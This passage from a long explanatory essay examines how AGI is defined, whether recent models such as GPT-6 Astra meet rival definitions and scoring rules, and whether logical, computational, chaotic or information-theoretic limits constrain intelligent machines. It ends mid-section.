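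The paper then tests a claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human mental abilities, learning efficiency or a ladder of capability levels. The economic definition can't be applied without data on how much labour the systems replace. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details deserve caution, but the overall pattern is easy to believe because the definitions differ so much.

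If AGI is a contested concept in Gallie's sense, better models won't end the argument over the word, but that wouldn't make it meaningless. People who argue about whether a country is a democracy can still agree on whether it holds elections, jails journalists or lets courts overrule the government.

### Useful from a distance

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a region that somebody is driving to, with vague borders but a clear direction. A driver leaving Paris for the Alps needs to know which road to take, but not exactly where the Alps begin, and after a few hours she can tell that she is closer.

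Test results partly support the comparison. Across the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven and equally well on three, so it was closer to their target however the abilities are weighted. But progress toward one definition isn't always progress toward another. A developer who fills a system with ready-made professional skills may bring it closer to meeting OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's.

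Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term worked well when every AI system was narrow and far from any of those ideas. It no longer works, in her view, because today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'.

Toner's explanation is that progress has been uneven. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. The definitions of "adult" usually apply within a few years of each other, so the ambiguity rarely causes trouble, but one definition of AGI may apply many years before another. Toner recommends naming a specific milestone instead, such as AI that can do all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

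Irving's comparison is a good answer to the charge that the term is empty. But as Toner points out, the term can't be used to settle whether anyone has achieved AGI, the question people were arguing about by 2026.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI already existed. They compare models such as ChatGPT to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. They find the models general in the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of data they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions. They put particular weight on the last of these. A model that learns from its prompt can attempt any task someone can describe, including an invented one, such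 as finding pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

This is a good argument for breadth but a weaker one for level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes, and say fixing every flaw would amount to building a superintelligence. But a system could be much more capable than those models without being a superintelligence. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4, which came out the same year, it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

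Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from the idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think that clear examples are enough: humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

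1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. No human is perfect, has mastered every field or is superintelligent, so general intelligence can't require any of these.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. Current language models give us the same kind of evidence, and more of it than we ask of a person.
5. So it would be a double standard to deny that they have general intelligence.

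Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence the four authors use. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and she cites a 2025 experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The middle level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The authors think leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that very few humans reach the third.

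They also reply to critics who say that general intelligence requires more than this. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, so a machine doesn't need a working body. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, so a machine doesn't need goals of its own. A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year, so a machine doesn't need to learn quickly.

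Some of these replies depend on which definition they assume. The chess example works if AGI is about skill, but on Chollet's definition the slower master is less intelligent, other things being equal. Daniel Story points out in the Daily Nous discussion that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics ask for something humans can do, such as controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters because a machine could be generally intelligent in the everyday sense and still fail most definitions of AGI.

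Another problem is that none of the three levels of evidence tests whether a model can learn something on Monday and use it on Friday, as almost any healthy adult can. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of memory in 2025. The paper shows that many objections to AI require more than any individual human can do, but not that the models can do everything an ordinary human can.

### Can performance prove intelligence?

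The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) raises a more basic objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He thinks no performance, however good, could show that a computer is intelligent.

Feser finds three faults in the definition that Chen and colleagues use. If "cognitive tasks" means tasks that take intelligence, the definition is circular. It is also too broad, because it covers good imitations of intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include fool's gold. And it lists results of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of defining intelligence itself. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

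He then argues that we already know computers only imitate this. Stage magicians don't do real magic, however convincing they are, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. In the same way, he says, a computer processes symbols according to their physical properties and never their meaning, so more data and better algorithms will only make the imitation more convincing.

The charge of circularity is easy to answer by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a general reply to the charge that the definition lets in imitations. They argue that if passing a test isn't enough, critics should improve the test instead of adding rules about how the machine must work. This won't satisfy Feser, who thinks no test could be enough.

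The comparison with magic is the weakest part of Feser's argument. We know that the magician isn't doing magic because real magic would, by definition, take more than sleight of hand. But the two sides disagree about whether intelligence takes more than physical processing. Brain cells also respond to the physical properties of signals, and people still understand things. Feser could reply that the human intellect is more than the brain, but then his case depends on a disputed theory of the human mind and isn't the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" that he calls it. Whether an imitation is also the real thing depends on what the machine is imitating. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anybody wet, a simulated proof is a real proof if every step is valid.

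The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the objection in the Daily Nous discussion. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence can't just be a matter of giving the right outputs. He adds that knowing how a system came about should affect what we conclude from its behaviour, just as a shopper should inspect fruit more closely if she knows somebody is selling convincing fakes.

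Maudlin is right that performance doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can be strong evidence of it. A table covering every 20-word question in a 50,000-word vocabulary would need about 10^94 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real machine could store such a table, so a machine that answers these questions well must use a method that needs far less storage. Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because language models prove that a much smaller system can give good answers without intelligence. But this assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is what he needs to show.

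Neither objection makes the term AGI empty. Feser says what he thinks intelligence is and denies that computers have it, so he must think that "intelligent machine" means something. Neither objection applies to a definition like OpenAI's, which only concerns what a system can do. A machine that did most of the world's paid work would meet that definition whether or not it understood the work.

### GPT-6 Astra under rival definitions

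In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. The society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed.

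The society found no generally accepted test. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed the machine. The society also includes ten tasks proposed by Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. They chose tasks that differ substantially from each other, and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus, who doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, referred to these tasks in his response to Huang.

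The table sets Astra against a selection of definitions and tests.

| Definition or test | What it takes to pass | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at almost any task that people can pose and answer in words | Passes, if models from 2023 already did |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | Passes, if earlier models already did |
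| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a human in a text conversation | Evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Chollet | No fixed pass mark; efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Strong results on one kind of task |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten very different tasks | Disputed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | No published score |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
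| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | Can't attempt it without a robot |
| Legg and Hutter | No pass mark; success across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate an exact score |

Astra clearly meets only two of the definitions, and both come from people who thought that earlier models already qualified as AGI. By those definitions, AGI did not first arrive with Astra in September 2026. To defend the claim that it did, Huang or Brockman would need a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't.

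Learning efficiency is probably the best candidate. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

OpenAI's own charter doesn't obviously help Brockman. AGI Society quotes OpenAI's figures for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. None of these scores shows that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

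The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. We may learn a lot about OpenAI's research from the result, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the solution.

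### How the averaging rule changes the score

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gives the most detailed score of those in the table. It divides the 10 points for each ability among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points for induction and the 1 for adapting. The adapting point depends on a card-sorting test where the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Anyone can run the tasks by hand and replace them as better ones appear.

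| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A system can have a total score of 57 and still score zero on one ability. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that adding up the points lets strong abilities compensate for missing ones. He argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part often limits what the whole system can do.

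He therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and p controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati prefers to average the result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

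| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, which was one point higher.)

The 16 per cent figure isn't very meaningful. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a thousandth instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 31 per cent.

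Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles, are closer to his 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. Two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. The comparison is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to match.

The stricter rules also give strange results for people. A blind mathematician with no visual processing would get a harmonic mean of practically zero, even with full marks for everything else. Fourati accepts that the harmonic mean is too harsh by itself, so he averages over many rules, but someone also has to choose the range of rules.

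GPT-5 is not AGI under any of these rules, because a system scores 100 per cent only if it has full marks for all ten abilities. But the rules give different results for how far GPT-5 is from AGI and how much a given improvement would matter. If its score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61 per cent, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 per cent.

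## Would such a system have to understand what no human can?

None of the main definitions of AGI requires a machine to understand something that no human could. But many people think the term implies this, and some critics dismiss AGI because they find the idea absurd.

People who answer yes often confuse three claims, which are easy to separate in medicine. A machine with human-level breadth could do a family doctor's work, and could also learn bookkeeping or write a school play, without being outstanding at any of them. A machine with superhuman performance would diagnose illnesses better than the best specialists, but the specialists could still check its reasons against the scans. A machine with transcendent understanding would have reasons that no doctor could follow, however long she studied them.

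A system could be general without outperforming humans, and even if it did outperform them, it wouldn't have to understand anything they can't. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but a patient child could check its answers.

### Who has promised what

The heads of AI companies mostly promise superhuman performance and enormous benefits. Will Douglas Heaven (2025) quotes several of them in his MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI as smart as a "country of geniuses". Sam Altman of OpenAI says AGI will "massively increase abundance and prosperity", and Hassabis looks forward to an era when "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

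In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compares the AI he has in mind to a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. That is a big promise, but geniuses can usually explain their results to other people. He also says that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can, so he expects a machine that outperforms people but still has limits.

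Altman wrote in September 2024 that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", which the hostile commentary *Faith-based Futurism* quotes as prophecy. This is a claim about superhuman performance. His phrase "magic intelligence in the sky", from a 2023 interview, sounds more like the strongest claim, but he was describing the product that OpenAI sells.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence, would come in 2045. He also expects people to merge with the machines, so people would share whatever the machines understood.

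In a 2023 essay for the *Financial Times*, the investor Ian Hogarth warned of something closer to transcendence. He called it "God-like AI" because he thought the letters AGI didn't convey what was at stake, and he thought it could be a force beyond human control or understanding. A group called the Church of AI goes further and teaches that "at some point AI will have God-like powers".

Goertzel wrote in 2010 of "scientific 'future magic' much beyond our current understanding and imagination", as quoted on the website Globaia. But he predicted that "we" would develop it, and people may come to understand things they can't understand now. Schoolchildren now learn how radio works, though a medieval monk couldn't have made sense of it.

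### How AGI came to mean superintelligence

George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the idea of generality merged with that of superhuman intelligence. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

The pioneers of AGI contributed to this because they fully expected AGI to lead to superintelligence. As Goertzel puts it, "the human level is an arbitrary point". That prediction then became part of what people meant by "AGI". AGI and superintelligence are also hard to separate in practice. Any computer with abilities as broad as a human's would calculate faster than people and could store far more text, so it would be superhuman in some respects from the start.

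Working faster than a human is still far from understanding what no human can. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only does things he could do himself, but does them faster.

Journalists and officials now often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, an article in the German newspaper taz, treats them as the same thing and says company heads advertise it as all-knowing and almost godlike. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of AGI that range from human-level intelligence to "transhuman superintelligence life".

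On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are told to write "Super Intelligence" instead, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. But the new term keeps the old legal definition, which, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes programs that recommend films.

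### AGI as a quasi-religious belief

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, began noticing apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s. He says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship. God promised them a new world, and they would need a "glorious new body" to live in it. Kurzweil and others promise something similar, with a computer in place of the new body. Vox's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?* also draws a parallel with the Last Judgement, with AI as the perfect decision-maker and salvation or doom as the outcome. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has wondered whether much of the enthusiasm for AGI comes from "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture".

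Heaven prefers to compare AGI with a conspiracy theory. He thinks such theories need a story flexible enough to survive failure, a better future that only people who uncover hidden truths can reach, and a hope of escape from the horrors of this world. He argues that AGI has more or less all of these. When GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, they predicted a later arrival for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. Jeremy Cohen, a researcher Heaven interviewed, once studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that the dead must have brought it on themselves.

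The comparison is a little unfair on the forecasters. A sensible forecaster would move a date back after slow progress, whereas the group in Arizona had a belief that no death could disprove. But Heaven's criticism does apply to anyone who can't name a result that would change their mind. He also grants that the analogy isn't perfect and doesn't cancel the "often jaw-dropping" results of people who believe in AGI.

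William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, calls AGI an idol in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. He argues that its believers revere a machine at the expense of humanity, and ultimately of God. He says AGI's power as an idol comes from "the faith that it is attainable", not from whether it can be attained. He compares its believers to a cult that worships advanced aliens, and asks whether the members would still be idolaters if such aliens landed. He also believes that AGI is impossible, but accepts that he needs a separate argument about minds and machines to show this.

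He is right that it takes a separate argument. Suppose a car salesman calls every car on his lot reliable. He would say the same of a bad car, so the buyer should look at the engine instead of relying on his word. But his praise doesn't show that the car is unreliable. Likewise, if people predict AGI because they long for salvation or need investors, their confidence is poor evidence that AGI is coming, but it isn't evidence that AGI won't come.

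We can learn little about whether a theory is true from the motives of the person who proposed it. Johannes Kepler wrongly thought that God had spaced the planets to fit the five regular solids. He was also looking for divine harmonies when he found the correct law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Astronomers could tell which idea was right only by observing the planets.

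Some critics skip this step. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that AI warnings matter less for policy because they resemble old prophecies. But a warning can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. An essay in *Noema*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, argues that who gains from public belief in AGI is a more basic question than whether AGI will arrive. A government planning for the next decade needs an answer to both questions.

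### Limits that bind every reasoner

A machine that knew everything or could work out anything is impossible, for reasons that have nothing to do with its builders' motives.

Some of the limits are logical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D reads its own text, H's output about D must be wrong.

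This is the halting problem. No method solves it in every case, but people and computers can still settle many cases. In 2024 an online group finished working out which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a program, then some true statements of arithmetic do not follow from it. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others that do not follow.

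The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans escape this limit. A mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, they said, while a machine that works from the axioms can't prove it. But the statement is certain to be true only if the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians can be wrong about that. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, learned from a letter Bertrand Russell sent him in 1902 that his own axioms led to a contradiction.

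Other problems take too long to solve by any obvious method. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities has about 4.4 × 10^30 routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 140 trillion years. Better methods skip nearly all the routes, and programs have used them to find the shortest round trip through tens of thousands of cities. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every map, and most computer scientists suspect that there isn't one. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either, though it might find better shortcuts.

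A reasoner also needs evidence. If a Roman soldier tossed a coin and the result left no trace, the best anyone can ever do is give each side a probability of one half. Intelligence does help with traces that people have overlooked. The burned scrolls from Herculaneum seemed unreadable until researchers detected ink in X-ray scans of them. (Whether the training data limit a language model in this way is a separate question.)

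Chaos limits prediction even when the laws are known. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, its size after t days is:

error(t) = starting error × 2^(t/2)

Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and her forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, so her forecast lasts 10 days. With an instrument ten times as accurate, she starts with an error of 0.01 degrees, which takes about 8.3 doublings to reach 3.2 degrees, so her forecast lasts about 16.6 days. Each tenfold improvement adds only 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. To forecast a whole year further ahead, she would need measurements about 10^55 times as accurate.

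In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow faster than the large ones. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist known for his work on chaos, argued in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the instruments become.

None of these limits prevents a machine from being far more capable than people, because people are nowhere near most of them. A system could prove more theorems, find shorter routes and forecast storms several days earlier without being all-knowing.

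### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that complexity rules out even human-level machines. William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
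3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and anything more intelligent than AGI is impossible too.

In a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, averages over space and time lose important information, and behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is one of their main examples. A person's reply may depend on a remark from an hour ago or a quarrel from years ago, so they think no collection of past conversations could be an adequate sample for training a machine. They add that even an approximate model would fail because its errors would grow exponentially, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

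Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies that Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown a logical impossibility. Turing, by contrast, proved that a general solution to the halting problem would contradict itself. Landgrebe and Smith survey the existing kinds of mathematics and find that none works. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no future mathematics could work either. They admit that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that the necessary revolution would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

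This reply is correct but doesn't show much on its own, because many logically possible things will never be built. An investor would be as interested to hear that AGI was a thousand years away as to hear that it was impossible.

More damagingly, Rapaport also sees no reason why AGI should need the near-perfect models that Landgrebe and Smith demand. They want self-driving cars, for example, to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. People also have to get by with very incomplete models of the world, because anyone who tried to take in every detail would never act. Rapaport takes this point from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that thinking works only because it leaves things out.

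A machine also does not have to copy the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, by going through the same steps, from simulating it, by getting the same results using any method. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also observes that human intelligence covers a range, so there is no standard brain to copy and an AGI only needs to perform somewhere within that range.

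The claim about growing errors fails for a similar reason. (Rapaport reads it as a claim about computing time, but it seems to be about chaos.) A computer model of the atmosphere diverges from the actual weather after a couple of weeks, but it goes on producing realistic weather, including plausible storms. In the same way, a model of one woman's brain might soon diverge from what she thinks and still think sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may show that nobody can predict a person in detail. But an engineer doesn't have to predict a mind to build one, just as evolution didn't need a mathematical model to produce human brains.

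Language models are evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claims about conversation. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport concedes that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, although he doesn't think it understands what it writes. Its developers trained it without equations that predicted its replies, and then looked at what it did.

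### Are there truths that humans could never grasp?

An AGI could still have transcendent understanding in a more modest sense. It might understand some things that human minds can't, even if it is subject to all the limits on reasoning.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there are probably things no human can understand. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind is closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons still exist. McGinn thought that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We can't learn about brain cells through introspection or see experiences by observing a brain. He argued that any theory we build from observations of the brain will use more concepts of the same physical kind. So consciousness may have a natural explanation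 that we can't reach.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls human beings "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares human thought to a basic computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An alien or an AGI might think faster and remember more, but he thinks people can make up the difference with paper, computers and patience. He adds that a part of reality that could never be explained would be no different from a supernatural one.

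McGinn's comparison with monkeys is weaker than it seems, because people, unlike monkeys, write down their failures and pass them on to others, who invent better notation. People have learned to work with quantum mechanics and spaces of many dimensions, which nobody can picture. Scientists have also introduced concepts that don't resemble what they observed. Gregor Mendel, for example, counted peas of different shapes and colours, and inferred hidden factors that pass from parent to offspring. It isn't obvious why scientists who study consciousness could never do the same.

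But Deutsch doesn't quite show that people can understand everything. A patient person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, one instruction at a time, and still have no idea what it was for. In the same way, someone could follow every step of an explanation without understanding it. Deutsch could reply that people understand things by inventing and criticising explanations rather than by mechanically following steps. That is a plausible account of how science works, but it doesn't guarantee that the process will always succeed, or succeed within a lifetime.

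Nobody can settle this question by giving an example of a truth beyond human understanding, because anyone who understood it well enough to explain it would show that humans can understand it. The best evidence would be indirect. McGinn's view would look much more plausible if a machine's theory made accurate predictions for decades and people still couldn't understand it despite extensive teaching by the machine, but this hasn't happened.

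The idea of AGI doesn't depend on whether Deutsch or McGinn is right. If Deutsch is right, an AGI could think faster than people but couldn't understand anything that people couldn't in principle understand. If McGinn is right, a mind that forms concepts differently might understand consciousness even though we can't, but an AGI with human abilities probably couldn't understand it either.

### Too long to check by hand

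A proof can also be too long for any human to read. In 2016 three computer scientists, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, settled whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof filled about 200 terabytes. Reading it at 1,000 characters a minute without a break would take roughly 380,000 years.

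Yet nothing in the proof is beyond human understanding. Anyone can understand the question, each step is simple, and people can study the program that checks the steps. A reader with unlimited time could check every step herself. The same is true of an AI-written proof if a program can check it line by line. Unlimited time wouldn't help with a truth to which humans were cognitively closed.

The coloring proof doesn't give a satisfying reason why the limit is 7,825 and not some other number. Perhaps somebody will find one, or perhaps the only reason is that all the cases happen to come out that way.

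The same problem occurs in chess. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves. Grandmasters can verify that the moves win but can't explain the purpose of most of them.

Some superhuman chess can be taught to people. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues looked for ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from records of human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with the moves AlphaZero would choose. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kinds than they had before. Four players are a small sample, and the researchers had picked ideas that seemed teachable. Still, AlphaZero was far stronger than any human, and the grandmasters could learn at least some of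 what it had discovered.

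## Is a model limited to the information in its training data?

Some sceptics accept that AGI is possible but think that language models will never get there, because a model can't know more than the text it learned from. Their argument has a precise version:

1. The world affects what people write.
2. A model learns about the world only from what people have written.
3. Processing a text can't add information about the world.
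4. So a model can't contain more information about the world than its training text does.
5. So a model can't know or do anything that the authors of the text couldn't.

The third step is a mathematical theorem, and the fourth follows if the second is true. But the second stops being true once a system makes observations of its own, and the fifth doesn't follow from the fourth.

### The data-processing inequality

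Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty for someone who hasn't seen the result. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(world; text) = H(world) − H(world | text)

H(world) is a reader's uncertainty about the world before she reads the text, and H(world | text) is her average uncertainty afterwards. Suppose a witness sees the coin land and reports the result correctly 90 per cent of the time. The reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with about 0.47, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss.

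The theorem behind the third step is the data-processing inequality:

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

"World" means the facts in question, "text" means the whole training set, and "model" means the parameters after training. The inequality holds if the text is the model's only connection to those facts. Training can also use random numbers, as long as they are independent of the facts.

The proof is short. Suppose a reader already has the text, and somebody gives her the model as well. She learns nothing more about the world, because the model came from the text. So the text and the model together carry exactly as much information about the world as the text alone. But together they can't carry less than the model does by itself, since she could always ignore the text. In symbols:

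I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text and model) = I(world; text)

A reader who has only the witness's report can't name the result correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she translates the report, summarises it or runs it through a supercomputer. Similarly, if a model's training text contains no trace of a fact, no amount of computing on that text will recover it.

### Text can contain more than its authors knew

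The inequality compares the model with the whole text, not with any one author. Suppose three witnesses watch the same toss, and each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A reader who goes with the majority will be right 97.2 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the witnesses. The three reports together carry about 0.86 bits about the toss, compared with 0.53 for one. So a model can be more accurate than every author it learned from without breaking the theorem. (This works only if the authors make different mistakes. If all three witnesses stood behind the same pillar, counting votes wouldn't help much.)

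Separate texts can also imply something that nobody has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some of them.

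Records can even contain information about things that nobody has knowingly seen. In the 1840s astronomers had decades of measurements showing that Uranus kept straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier used these measurements to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. The inequality allows this, because Le Verrier worked out what the measurements implied without adding any information about Neptune to them.

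### Information and computation

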